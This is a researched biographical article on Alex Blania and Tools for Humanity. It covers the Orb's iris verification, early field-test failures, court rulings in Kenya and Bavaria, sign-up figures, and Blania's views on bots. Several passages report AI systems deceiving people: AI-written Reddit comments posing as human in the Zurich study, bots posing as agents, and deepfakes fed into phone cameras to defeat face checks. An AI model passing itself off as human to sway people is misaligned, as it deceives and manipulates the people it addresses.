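# Alex Blania: from physics student to chief executive of Tools for Humanity

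## From physics in Erlangen to chief executive, 2018 to 2021

Alex Blania (born around 1994) is a German entrepreneur and the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, which aims to give every person on Earth a digital proof that they are human. He trained as a physicist. Around the start of 2020, he left his master's research to join a project that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Max Novendstern, a fintech entrepreneur, had started the year before.

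Tools for Humanity is a for-profit company that develops hardware and software for World, an identity and payments network called Worldcoin until 2024. A separate non-profit, now called the World Foundation, has been the network's steward since 2022. The Orb is a spherical camera that photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and have not enrolled before. Someone who passes receives proof of personhood, evidence that an online account belongs to a human who has only one such proof. (The company now prefers the term "proof of human".) Many people also receive some of the network's cryptocurrency, WLD, for signing up.

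### Physics in Erlangen and California

Blania studied at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in northern Bavaria. FAU lists his subjects as physics and industrial engineering, and features him in a video series about its alumni. He had been building machines since he was a boy. Vance (2024), in *Bloomberg Decodes the Worldcoin Orb Factory*, mentions a vertical farm and an automatic beetle counter for monitoring forest health.

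For his master's research he went to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, also in Erlangen, where Florian Marquardt, one of the institute's directors, supervised him. The Org's *Alex Blania*, an undated career profile, lists him there from April 2018, with an additional research post at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from July 2019. IQ.wiki's *Alex Blania* gives February 2019 for Max Planck and September 2019 for Caltech, and no public source settles which dates are right. By either account, he had been in California for only a few months when he received the email that changed his career. IAPP's *Alex Blania*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists his Caltech post at the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter. Some online summaries of his life wrongly place a Max Planck institute at Caltech.

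He studied the use of deep learning on quantum systems. Physicists use neural networks here because quantum systems take so many numbers to describe. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit, can be in a combination of two states at once, and a full description of *n* qubits takes 2^*n* numbers, which is 1,024 for ten qubits and about a quadrillion for fifty. A neural network is, roughly, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the formula gives the right outputs ("deep" means that the formula has many layers). A trained network may be able to predict how a quantum system will behave without tracking all 2^*n* numbers, or to choose what to do to the system next.

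A good example of the second use comes from Marquardt's group, though Blania did not co-write the paper. Qubits lose their information to noise very quickly, and an experimenter can't check them directly because measuring a qubit disturbs it. The standard remedy is to spread the information over several qubits and make indirect measurements, which reveal that an error has happened without revealing the information itself. Fösel, Tighineanu, Weiss and Marquardt (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks for Quantum Feedback*, had a neural network find such schemes by trial and error on a handful of simulated qubits. At each step the network picked an operation or a measurement, and it earned a reward according to how much of the original information was still recoverable. This first network had access to the full simulated quantum state, which no experimenter has. A second network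 then learned to imitate it from the measurement results alone, so the second could in principle run on a real device.

Many researchers were working in this field by the time Blania left it. The programme for the American Physical Society's March 2020 meeting listed at least five sessions titled "Machine learning for quantum matter" (APS, 2020). Blania's own contribution is hard to say, because his biographies list no paper, and The Org mentions a master's thesis in connection with Caltech but gives no title.

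The sources also disagree about which degrees he holds. The Org credits him with a Master of Science from FAU but also describes him as "on leave" from the Max Planck Institute, which would be odd if he had finished. IAPP says he has a dual bachelor's degree in physics and industrial engineering and left his studies for Tools for Humanity. Vance, who interviewed him, also says he dropped out. Swisspreneur, a Swiss podcast, credits him with only a bachelor's degree and gives the second subject as mechanical engineering, probably by mistake. OpenAI, introducing him as a speaker, mentioned degrees in both subjects from Erlangen without giving their level, and said only that he "studied physics at Caltech".

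In Fortune, Schwartz (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin, the eyeball-scanning crypto project*, called Blania a physics Ph.D. student when he was recruited. That looks like a mistake, because German universities normally require a master's degree for admission to a doctorate, and every account with any detail about his research describes him as working towards the master's. He most likely earned a bachelor's degree in two subjects and began a master's that he did not finish, and the one profile that conflicts with this is internally inconsistent.

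### The email of October 2019

Blania was trying to get into the startup business well before anyone recruited him. At Caltech he spent many evenings reading the blogs of Altman and Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*. Vance writes that Blania drove a worn-out Toyota Corolla to San Francisco on weekends to meet people. In 2019 he applied to Y Combinator, which Altman had run until that year. He kept writing to investors afterwards, and some made introductions for him.

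In October 2019 Blania received an email from Novendstern, whom he does not seem to have known. Novendstern, a Harvard graduate, had worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and at Wave, a money-transfer startup. He and Altman had been discussing a global cryptocurrency and were looking for technical people. The email came with a two-page statement of the idea, which Blania told Vance he could not understand. Blania took two weeks off from his studies to read about cryptocurrency and universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, which had interested Altman for years.

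Blania's accounts of what happened next differ slightly. In BlockBeats' *Sam Altman talks about Worldcoin* (2023), a translation of an interview with the podcast Bankless, he recalled driving to San Francisco, talking several times with Novendstern, and then having an interview with Altman. They spent more time together before he became a co-founder. He also said in that interview that he had read about Bitcoin fairly early, whereas he told Vance that he had known nothing about cryptocurrency. In both accounts, Altman and Novendstern wanted him for his technical ability.

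Blania and Altman met over cappuccinos. In TIME's reconstruction, Altman told Blania that he was certain of three things. The first was that smarter-than-human AI was coming, and that soon nobody would be able to assume a human had made what they read, saw or heard online. The second was that cryptocurrency and other decentralised technologies would be a great force for change. The third was that the value of any cryptocurrency network depended on its scale.

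Altman's plan for reaching that scale came from PayPal, which had spent less than $10 million of its early funding on building its app and around $70 million on referrals, paying $10 in credit to each new user and another $10 to whoever had invited them. Altman proposed to do the same with his own currency. New users would get tokens for joining, more users would (in theory) make the tokens worth more, and the higher price would attract more users. This approach is attractive to a startup because it can create the tokens at no cost to itself, whereas PayPal had to find dollars.

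If a project gives money to everyone who joins, one person can join many times to collect more. Suppose each new account earns $20 in tokens and a fake account costs nothing to make. Someone with a simple script could then open ten thousand accounts and collect $200,000. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and in the Bankless interview Altman described resistance to it as the first big problem the project had to solve. UBI has the same problem. Altman had helped fund a study that paid people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month, but a payment to the whole world would need a way to ensure that nobody collected twice and that no software collected at all. The project therefore needed a test of whether a person was real and new to the system, and Altman's first idea was to scan palms.

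It is unclear how much of this Altman said in 2019. The accounts of the meeting all date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made worries about convincing machines common, and people tend to remember their early reasoning in light of later events. The earliest press report gives some idea of how the founders presented the project before then. Bloomberg revealed its existence on 29 June 2021, in the story that appears as Bloomberg Law's *Altman Wants to Scan Your Eyeball in Exchange for Cryptocurrency* (2021). In the full text, which NDTV reprinted, Altman talks about UBI and the redistribution of wealth, and Blania about people who have no access to financial systems. Neither connects the project with AI. A job advertisement from the same period described a device that would ensure the "humanness and uniqueness" of everyone who signed up, but the purpose of that check was to protect the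 handout.

That is not proof that the AI argument came later. Altman and Blania spoke to Bloomberg only because its reporters had found out about the project, and they may have kept to the part that was easiest to explain. Altman was running an AI laboratory at the time and told Bankless that his work there was the main source of the idea. Still, Schwartz wrote that the founders had first positioned Worldcoin as a company about UBI, and that the excitement over AI then gave it renewed purpose. It seems likely that all three convictions were there at the start, with the money well ahead of the bots. (Blania later stopped talking about UBI at the company.)

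Blania accepted. He told TIME that most people who heard the plan, including Silicon Valley investors, "told us we were very stupid or crazy or insane." In the Bankless interview, he said the real work started in January 2020, with a founding team of four people fresh from university.

The plan was to build everything in San Francisco. In March 2020 Blania boarded a plane to Germany to ask old classmates how to design a first-rate biometric system. Just before take-off, President Trump announced that the US border would close. Blania expected to be stuck for a month or two. Instead, he set up a second base for the company in Erlangen, where his team built the first Orb.

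### Who was chief executive, and from when?

Career profiles are decent evidence that Blania joined the company in January 2020, especially as his own account agrees, but rather weak evidence that he joined as chief executive. The Org lists him as chief executive since that month, and IQ.wiki gives the first of the month, which looks like a placeholder. Such profiles often pair a person's current title with the date they joined, even if they started under a different title.

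Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin*, gives a fuller account, in which Altman founded the company alongside Novendstern and "hired" Blania as its chief executive. In this account Blania joined an existing company, and the corporate record seems to support that. Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corp*, an automated digest of company registers and securities filings, gives the date of incorporation in Delaware as 26 June 2019, almost four months before Novendstern's email. The digest is no substitute for the documents, but its date fits well with Blania's recollection that Altman and Novendstern had been working on the idea for about six months before January 2020. The date is harder to reconcile with Altman's statement to Bloomberg that he conceived the idea in late 2019.

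Startups often call later arrivals co-founders, but putting a student of 25 or 26 in charge was bolder. He may not have been entirely new to running a company, since Ithildin also lists him as the former managing director of kowly UG, a small Erlangen firm that later went into liquidation. His speaker biographies don't mention this role, and the digest gives no dates for it.

However, two sources give Novendstern the title of chief executive. *Worldcoin co-founder leaves firm to start 'Blackrock for new economy'* (Oleh, 2022), a repost of an August 2022 TechCrunch story, describes him as the "former chief executive of Worldcoin". LittleSis, a database of business and political connections, lists him as chief executive and co-founder. Supposing that Novendstern ran Worldcoin while Blania ran Tools for Humanity does little to resolve the conflict, because reporters in those years used "Worldcoin"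 as the name of the company, and the foundation did not yet exist.

The evidence fits two accounts. Novendstern may have been chief executive during the second half of 2019, when the company was little more than two people with other jobs, and given up the title when Blania arrived. In that case The Org, TechCrunch and Fortune are all correct. Or Novendstern may have remained chief executive through 2020 and perhaps into 2021, with Blania joining as the technical founder and taking over later. In that case TechCrunch is still correct, but the profiles give Blania his present title too early, and Fortune treats his hiring and promotion as one event.

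The company's filings nearly settle the matter. An American company that sells shares privately has to file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, naming its executive officers and directors. According to Ithildin's digest, the 2021 form listed Novendstern as President and chief financial officer. A second digest from the same site, *Tools for Humanity Corporation*, lists him as chief financial officer and secretary, so at least one of them contains an error. If he was President, he may have been the senior officer, since some companies use the title that way. He could equally have looked after the business side in America under a chief executive who had to stay in Bavaria with the hardware. Neither digest shows how the 2021 form described Blania, if it listed him at all.

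The firm date is 29 June 2021, when Bloomberg described Blania, then 27, as the head of the venture and Altman as an adviser with no part in daily operations. Benzinga's *This Startup Will Scan Your Eyeballs In Exchange For Crypto* (2021) said that Blania and Novendstern handled those operations. But Benzinga was summarising Bloomberg, whose text does not contain that claim, and may have inferred it from Altman's lack of involvement. By the Form D of March 2022, Novendstern was no longer listed, and the officers were Blania, Altman and the company's chief legal officer, Thomas Scott.

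So Blania was running the company by the middle of 2021 at the latest, and quite possibly from January 2020. The first reading seems more likely because it doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Nobody has published an announcement of the appointment, a board resolution or an interview from 2020 confirming it. Dealroom's *Tools for Humanity* gives an entry number in the German company register at Fürth, and that entry might show when Blania took formal charge of the German subsidiary, but not when he became chief executive of the American parent.

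Novendstern left in 2021, according to Schwartz. TechCrunch didn't report his departure until August 2022, but it described him as having already left, and his absence from the March 2022 form is consistent with the earlier date. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that he was no longer at the company but still advised it. By then he was raising money for Mana, a venture that aimed to build an AI system to pick and invest in companies. Neither he nor the company seems to have explained publicly why he left.

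Sources differ on whether to name Novendstern as a founder. Speaker biographies of Blania from OpenAI and Blockworks (*Alex Blania*) both list him among the network's co-founders. *Building technology for humans in the age of AI*, the front page of Tools for Humanity's website, gives 2019 as the company's founding year and names two founders, Blania and Altman.

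## Building the Orb, signing people up and answering regulators

### The workshop in Erlangen

Stuck in Germany from March 2020, Blania had to build the device with the people he could find there. He recruited Fabian Bodensteiner, a former classmate who ran a hardware consultancy in Erlangen and had spare office space. Vance describes a cramped room full of circuit boards and cameras, with a bed where the two men slept next to the hardware.

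The team spent its first months choosing what to scan. Checking that someone has not enrolled before is much harder than checking that they are alive, because the number of comparisons grows with the number of users. A system that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is excellent for a phone, which only compares a face with its owner's. In a database of 18 million people, roughly World's current size, the same system would match a newcomer with 18 strangers on average and turn away nearly every newcomer as a duplicate.

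The team rejected faces and fingerprints because irises vary far more, even between identical twins, and are harder to fake. The only existing system that seemed to meet the requirements was India's national identity database, which uses iris scans. Blania has often said that he would have preferred another answer. "It's just the only solution we found," he told BuzzFeed News in 2022.

The founders made the Orb a shiny sphere because they wanted a spectacle, although a plain box would have been easier to manufacture. CoinDesk's *What is inside the sphere?* (2023) describes an early prototype that had two eyeballs, a mouth and a robotic voice, and dispensed metal tokens holding the keys to real Bitcoin. Blania hoped people would take cryptocurrency more seriously if they could hold something, but the team soon dropped the idea.

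Blania did the first street test himself. In a German park, he offered a young woman free Bitcoin in exchange for a scan. She asked whether he was crazy, but her friend agreed to be scanned. By the summer of 2021, the team had a prototype ready to test in Erlangen's main square. It beeped when people needed to move closer or further away, while an engineer debugged the software over a wireless connection. One team member remembered the day as terrible.

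Blania was learning to manage at the same time. He told CoinDesk that, apart from his technical depth, he had thought he was a terrible chief executive. Altman arranged for someone to meet him every week and tell him what he was doing badly. One of these coaches, Matt Mochary, who had also coached Altman, taught basics such as how to run a staff meeting.

### How a verification works

A person downloads the World App and shows a QR code to the Orb. A wide-angle camera captures the scene, a neural network predicts where the eyes are, and a telephoto lens turns to take close-ups of the irises. Other sensors measure body heat, depth and infrared light, and a neural network uses such readings to judge whether a living human is present. The depth and infrared sensors are meant to detect someone holding up a picture of an eye on a screen.

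Software then converts the iris image into an iris code, which is 12,800 binary digits long, according to TIME. Two photographs of the same eye never produce the same code, because the light, the angle and the eyelids change. Iris recognition systems therefore usually count the positions at which two codes differ. Codes from unrelated eyes differ at about half of them (here about 6,400), as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ at far fewer. The designers set a threshold between the two, and codes that differ at fewer positions than the threshold count as the same person's.

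To find out whether someone is new, the system has to compare their code with everyone else's, and a single database of millions of iris codes would be an obvious target for thieves. Worldcoin at first managed this data centrally, according to Vance, and later began splitting it between data centres with the help of universities and other outside parties. According to TIME, the Orb compares codes under encryption, turns the new code into several derivative codes that can't individually be traced back to the original, encrypts them, deletes the only copies of the keys and sends each derivative to a different server.

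In a simplified version, the number 7 can be hidden on three servers by picking two random numbers below 100, say 52 and 81, and then a third, 74, that makes the total (207) end in 07. Each server stores one of these shares, and even two shares together reveal nothing about the 7. If a second secret is split the same way, each server can subtract its share of the second from its share of the first. The three results add up to the difference between the secrets (ignoring the hundreds), though no server holds either secret. World's scheme is far more elaborate, but it uses the same kind of trick to work out how far apart two iris codes are without revealing the codes to the servers.

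If the comparison finds no match, the person receives a World ID on their phone, and the Orb deletes its own copy of the data. A website that accepts the World ID receives only confirmation that the visitor is human.

People who change their minds can delete the iris code on their phone, but the derivatives stay on the servers. The network can only limit each person to one World ID if it permanently keeps something by which it can recognise everyone it has enrolled. Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, gave TIME two examples of what could happen if people could delete all their data. Someone could enrol, sell their tokens, delete their data and visit another Orb, which would treat them as new and let them collect the tokens again. Someone suspended from a platform could get a new identity in the same way.

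### Field tests, 2021 to 2022

The company tested its Orbs through independent contractors, called Orb operators, who took them to campuses, shopping centres and villages. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin, Now Valued at $1B, Has Grand Plans* (2021) reported 130,000 sign-ups and about 30 Orbs in October 2021. By April 2022 the company had collected nearly half a million iris scans. BuzzFeed News had by then obtained confidential documents and accounts from eight current and former operators.

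Many early users had signed up for $20 worth of a token that did not exist yet. Their vouchers were worth nothing, and they sent the operators hundreds of angry messages. Blania accepted that people were upset, and said that in some places communication and marketing "could have been clearer and better". He rejected the suggestion that the company was harvesting eye scans in return for a currency that might prove worthless.

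Operators also complained about pay. They normally earned $3 per sign-up, and some bonuses came late, which the company called an "isolated outlier". In March 2022 it introduced a new scheme in certain markets, paying $5.30 for a user who claimed tokens in the app at least three times and $0.60 for one who did not. Operators earned more than before only if over about 51% of the people they signed up made the three claims, and nobody could spend the tokens yet. Some operators announced a strike. A year later Blania told CoinDesk that a similar arrangement was a remedy for careless sign-ups, because it gave operators a reason to make sure users understood the project. The old scheme did reward haste, but the new one moved much of the risk to the contractors.

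Police in Zimbabwe detained at least two operators, according to three of their colleagues. Blania confirmed that there had been detentions and said there had been "less than five" incidents.

The Orb was meant to establish that each person was unique, so the most damaging finding was that some people had signed up more than once. One operator admitted to repeatedly scanning about 20 friends in a night to raise the numbers. Blania said that repeat sign-ups had "definitely" occurred and that some early prototypes had not worked properly. A 2023 Forbes investigation, whose opening OODA Loop reproduces, also reported a flaw that allowed multiple sign-ups. According to Forbes, an Orb in Erlangen failed several times in August 2021 to record the iris of one of the company's top executives. Three people involved with the company told Forbes that the early Orbs had particular trouble scanning Asian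 people. This was a serious fault in a system meant for everyone on Earth, and the company was already testing in Indonesia.

Blania told CoinDesk in October 2021 that the company did not store the photographs of people's eyes anywhere, but BuzzFeed News found six months later that it had been storing iris scans to train its algorithms, a use that its consent form mentioned. Blania may have been describing the finished system rather than the tests, but anyone deciding whether to look into an Orb that autumn would have wanted to know the difference. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin signs outsourcing deal to ramp up production* (2023) reports that, according to the company's product head, by March 2023 the Orb destroyed the data unless the user opted in.

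MIT Technology Review published an even harsher investigation in April 2022, accusing the company's representatives of deceptive marketing and of failing to obtain meaningful consent. Blania told CoinDesk that the article predated the company's Series A funding, which he admitted was no excuse, and that almost everything had changed since. Investors had already valued the company at $1 billion six months before the article. He was angrier about the charge of colonialism, and replied that more than half of the users at the time came from richer countries such as Norway and Finland. If that figure is right, it disproves the claim that the company scanned only poor people, but not the claim that it treated them badly.

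### Kenya

Worldcoin launched publicly on 24 July 2023, when its token began trading. Roberts (2023) reported that more than 2 million people had been scanned by then. Regulators in several countries announced investigations within weeks, and the dispute in Kenya became the most serious.

In April 2022, well before the launch, Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told BuzzFeed News that her office had not known that Worldcoin was collecting Kenyans' biometric data and sending it abroad. Blania said at the time that the company did a "very big legal deep dive" before entering any country. That June the commissioner directed the company to restrict its data processing for 60 days, or until it could show a lawful basis. The company told her office that it would carry on.

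After the launch, thousands of people came to Nairobi's main convention centre for a promised 7,000 shillings (about $50) in tokens, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. The government suspended the scans within days, citing security.

Blania appeared before a parliamentary committee in Nairobi on 6 September 2023 and defended the Orb's safety. A photograph in The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* shows him there that day with his head of policy and chief legal officer. On the same day, the data commissioner found two Tools for Humanity companies liable for breaching the right to privacy, according to CIPIT, a law and technology research centre at Nairobi's Strathmore University.

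Twelve days later Kithure Kindiki, the interior minister, said that Kenyan authorities had tried to detain Blania and that the United States had blocked them. The company replied that nobody had detained Blania or any of its employees. That denial leaves open whether Kenyan officials tried to detain him and whether American officials intervened, because a blocked attempt would also have left him free.

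In June 2024 the Director of Public Prosecutions closed the inquiry with no police action, and the company announced that it would return to Kenya. In *Inside the Worldcoin Orb factory*, Vance (2024) counted Kenya among the countries that Blania's team had persuaded to lift their bans. But the decision not to prosecute did not establish that the data collection was lawful, and a group of civil society organisations already had a case before the High Court.

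On 5 May 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled against the company on every main point in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025). The judge found that it had begun collecting iris and face scans without valid registration, had failed to carry out the required impact assessment (the company insisted it had submitted one), and had continued in "utter defiance" of the commissioner's directive. She also held that the users' consent was invalid. Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, but the company had offered tokens in return for it, its disclosures were vague, and operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. In 2022 the company had told BuzzFeed News that operators were there to explain those terms to people in their own languages.

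The court quashed the decision to collect the data. It barred further collection without a proper impact assessment or with consent obtained using cryptocurrency. It also gave the company seven days to delete the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. Katiba Institute, one of the organisations that brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion and credited the commissioner with ensuring full compliance. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, still cited the ruling in October 2026 and did not mention an appeal.

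### Bavaria

The company's German base gave Bavaria's data protection authority influence across the European Union, because under EU rules the regulator where a company has its main European establishment usually leads on cases that affect users across the bloc. The authority's investigation became public in 2023. TIME reported in May 2025 that the authority had found "fundamental data protection issues" with the Orb and had ordered the company to let European users delete their data completely, including any data derived from it.

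The case depends on whether a derivative code is personal data. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but the right does not cover data that is truly anonymous. Kieran argues that the derivatives are anonymous because neither World nor anyone else can link them to a person. However, the system is designed to use them to recognise a returning user among millions of others, even if it does not have her name. Kieran also argues that full deletion would let cheats back in, which is a good reason to want an exception but does not show that the data is anonymous.

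The company appealed, and in May 2025 the regulator was reassessing its decision. No published outcome appears to settle whether the order stands. If it does, the company would have to give up its strict limit of one sign-up per person in Europe or find a way to enforce it without keeping any data from people who leave.

### Staying out of the United States

Blania kept the token out of the United States for almost two years after the launch. Americans could visit an Orb at a few shops and get a World ID, but they received no WLD. He told TIME that American regulation of cryptocurrency was uncertain and that Altman was "a very high profile target", so they had decided to "let other companies fight that fight" and enter once the situation was clearer.

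He credited President Trump with clearing it by relaxing the rules, and in March 2025 he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. Altman and Blania presented the American launch in San Francisco on 30 April, and it began the next day in six cities. The company planned to bring in 7,500 Orbs over the following year, having made 3,300 in total by August 2024.

The caution seems sensible as a legal strategy, but it meant the company did most of its early work on people in other countries, some of which were much less able to hold it to account.

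### Targets and results

CoinDesk reported in October 2021 that some of the company's models projected over a billion people scanned by 2023. Blania later gave Bloomberg a lower forecast for the end of 2022, which The Block compared with the actual results the following March. The 50 million target comes from TIME, and the latest total comes from Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*, an early 2026 interview with Blania.

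| Target | Due | Result | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion people | 2023 | Just over 2 million (July 2023) | 0.2% |
| 6,000 Orbs | End of 2022 | 250 in circulation (March 2023) | 4% |
| 20–30 million users | End of 2022 | 1.3 million (March 2023) | 4–7% |
| 50 million verified | End of 2025 | 12 million (May 2025) | 24% |
| 50 million verified | End of 2025 | 17.8 million (February 2026) | 36% |

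The percentages are slightly too high where the count came after the deadline, and the early totals probably include some people who signed up twice. Orbs have verified 17.8 million people, while the World App has about 38 million users. The company often quotes the two figures together.

Much of the early shortfall was due to hardware. Blania had expected to produce 4,000 Orbs a month from November 2021, but in March 2023 the manufacturer, Jabil, could make only 400. He admitted to TIME in 2025 that verification was well behind schedule.

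The American launch does not seem to have sped up sign-ups. The total rose from a little over 6 million in August 2024 to about 12 million in May 2025, and by another 5.8 million over the next nine months. New American users may have made up for losses elsewhere. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025, the Philippines ordered it to stop that October, and Thailand did the same in November and demanded the deletion of data from 1.2 million people.

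"Everything below hundreds of millions doesn't mean much to us," Blania told Sourcery. At the latest pace of about 650,000 people a month, World would need more than ten years to reach a hundred million people and about 125 years to reach the billion that the company once expected by 2023.

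## What Blania argues in public

Blania argues that AI systems will soon pass for people online and that tools for spotting them will fail, so people will need a way to prove that they are human. He considers governments a poor source of that proof because their IDs threaten anonymity and do not work across borders. It should instead, he says, come from an open protocol that protects its users' privacy.

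Blania made this case at the OpenAI Forum in 2023, where Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, questioned him. He made it again in 2025 to privacy professionals at the IAPP's annual summit, with Altman joining by video. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2026) lists him among the innovators.

### Passing for human

Blania told Blockworks in an early interview that "proving humanness on the internet is gonna become this major topic" because agents would be able to behave like people. His favourite evidence is a University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to change their views. The researchers posted AI-written comments without telling the users, and TIME reported that these were up to six times more successful than human comments at changing minds.

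In Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), Blania stressed that the AI had studied each person's politics and past comments. One of the hosts offered a simpler explanation, that the bots had time to write long replies on a forum where most posts go unanswered. If that accounts for some of their advantage, it hardly weakens Blania's case, since software can readily spend that time.

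Blania's claim about detection is harder to assess. He told Sourcery in February 2026 that fighting bots "will be a lost cause". Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports a test of six detection tools that seems to support his claim. But Resemble AI, which ran the test, also sells a detector that caught at least 98.8% of the same agents. Taken at face value, the results show that many current tools work poorly, but they don't show that detection is impossible.

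The claim is hard to accept as stated, though, because the company gave no sample size and did not say how often its tool mistakes a person for an agent. A detector could catch 100% of agents by flagging every visitor. Even a 1% error rate would mean wrongly flagging 10,000 people on a site with a million human visitors.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that bots testing stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace while posing as AI agents. A real AI agent, in contrast, posed as an ordinary desktop browser.

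Even if detection fails, it doesn't follow that everyone needs proof of personhood. A site could, for example, charge a small fee for each account, which would make ten thousand fake accounts expensive but would also keep out some people who can't pay.

### Why not government ID?

One alternative to biometrics is a web of trust, in which people vouch for each other and a long history of online activity counts as evidence. In StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026), a transcript of the April 2026 episode of Andreessen Horowitz's a16z podcast, Blania says the founders rejected this almost immediately. An AI could keep up an account for years and vouch for five other AIs. (In 2023 he had said that the team built versions of all the main options.)

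Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought it would be very hard to distribute hardware around the world. As a compromise, he suggested that a project could start with biometrics and then let the verified people vouch for others. Blania told the OpenAI audience that he agreed in principle and had people working on the idea, but he expected agents to build up reputations too quickly.

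He has several objections to government ID. In 2023 he said that about 45% of the world's population had no digital identity suitable for the purpose, and that governments might attack such a system for geopolitical reasons. On the a16z podcast he added that Singapore's system is excellent but of little use to Meta, which has three billion users worldwide. According to TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025), an automated summary of an interview, he also warned that compulsory ID could let states track every page a person visits.

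Blania's own company has weakened the anonymity objection by building a way around it. World also accepts government documents with a readable chip, and he says the holder remains anonymous. Platforms have shown almost no interest in this option, which he attributes to the stigma of government ID.

His point about coverage is better, but it counts against World too. He estimated that about 55% of humanity had a usable digital identity in 2023, while Orbs have verified 18 million people, about 0.2% of humanity. The best remaining argument is that any system based on passports has to trust the states that issue them, and a state could issue passports for a million people who don't exist.

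### An open protocol with one main app

Blania told the IAPP summit that World ID users are "fully anonymous to the platform" and stay anonymous between platforms. Bavaria's regulator has disputed part of the company's argument about privacy, as described above. The protocol's openness is still mostly a plan.

In 2023 Blania warned that decentralisation was the hardest engineering problem and involved at least two unsolved research problems. He also said that only the company's own app supported the protocol, but that many others would come soon. Almost two years later, he told Bankless that "pretty much all the usage" still went through World App and that changing this was a big focus for him that year.

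Commercial incentives may also get in the way. On the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in Tools for Humanity, Blania said the company could build one of the most valuable networks in the world, with very strong network effects. Such effects tend to favour whoever is already largest. Email is an open protocol that has network effects and still supports many providers, but World has yet to attract a serious second provider.

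### Humans, their agents and other agents

Blania wants websites to distinguish between a human, an agent acting for a human and an agent acting for nobody in particular. He expects almost everyone to use agents, so a site that blocked all software would block its own customers. He worries instead about one person running hundreds of thousands of accounts.

His solution is delegation, in which a verified person gives an agent permission to do certain things, such as posting on their X account. The agent can then prove to a site that it acts for a unique human, and the site decides whether to let it in. If a ticket seller allows four tickets per person, someone with fifty agents still gets only four, because all fifty are linked to the same World ID, and the seller doesn't need to know whose ID it is.

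In 2023 Blania described this as a cap on how many agents each person can deploy. In TBPN Digest's stricter version, a credential can authorise only one agent. By October 2026 the idea had reached World's products. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) lists agent verification among World's new tools for banks.

The system also has to make sure the person who verified still controls the World ID. When an audience member at the OpenAI Forum asked what would stop people from passing theirs on, Blania said the phone would check the user's face against a picture from sign-up. He admitted that an attacker could get around this with software that imitates a phone. In 2026 he said old Android phones were a particular problem because someone can feed a deepfake directly into the camera stream. He said owners of these phones might have to go back to an Orb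 a couple of times a year.

None of this stops someone from verifying honestly and then taking money to authorise a stranger's agent, passing the face check every time. A fraudster would still have to pay a real person for each World ID, so large bot networks would become expensive but not impossible.

TIME points out another limit of World ID, which shows whether a human holds an account but not whether a human wrote its posts. Even if everyone had one, the world could still be full of AI-generated text and video. Blania is relaxed about people using AI to help them write, even on dating sites. But he argues that people watch TikTok largely because it has some connection to reality, and a World ID can't establish that connection.

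### His forecasts

Blania makes a lot of predictions, and some of them have deadlines.

| Source | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, May 2025 | The internet changes "very drastically" | May 2026 to May 2027 | Too vague to score |
| TBPN Digest, May 2025 | Bots go from about 1% to over 90% of content, or bot activity grows a hundredfold | May 2027 | No good measure of content |
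| Bankless, July 2025 | A capable open-source agent arrives and makes the bot problem ten times worse | Early 2026 | Agent arrived; tenfold rise unproven |
| Sourcery, February 2026 | AI drives 99.9% of internet traffic | None given | Bots just over half |
| Sourcery, February 2026 | X becomes unusable without new technical solutions | February 2028 at the latest | Open |
| StationLM, April 2026 | Bot activity grows more than a hundredfold | April 2027 to April 2028 | Open |

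The second forecast has two versions because TBPN Digest contradicts itself. In its key points, TBPN Digest says bots will go from roughly 1% of content to over 90% within 24 months. In its main text, it says today's bot activity is about 1% of what will exist in 24 months, and that AI will "eventually" generate well over 90% of content. The two versions differ greatly, since the first would require bot content to grow about 900-fold relative to human content, from 1 item for every 99 to 9 for every 1. Blania more likely said the second, since he repeated it almost word for word on the a16z podcast.

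His best prediction was probably about open-source agents. OpenClaw, an agent people can run themselves, had passed 200,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 2026.

The best recent figure for traffic comes from iGuRu.gr's *Για πρώτη φορά τα bots πέρασαν την ανθρώπινη κίνηση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report with charts from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Bot traffic overtook human traffic for the first time around June 2026. If human traffic stays constant, a hundredfold rise in bot traffic from that point would take the bots' share to about 99%, and a thousandfold rise to 99.9%. So traffic is moving towards what Blania predicted but is still very far from it.

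It is also a poor measure of the problem he describes, because many bots are crawlers and scrapers that never talk to anyone. The Wikimedia Foundation complained in April 2025 that AI scrapers were making Wikipedia too expensive to sustain, but the site's readers were not mistaking the scrapers for people.

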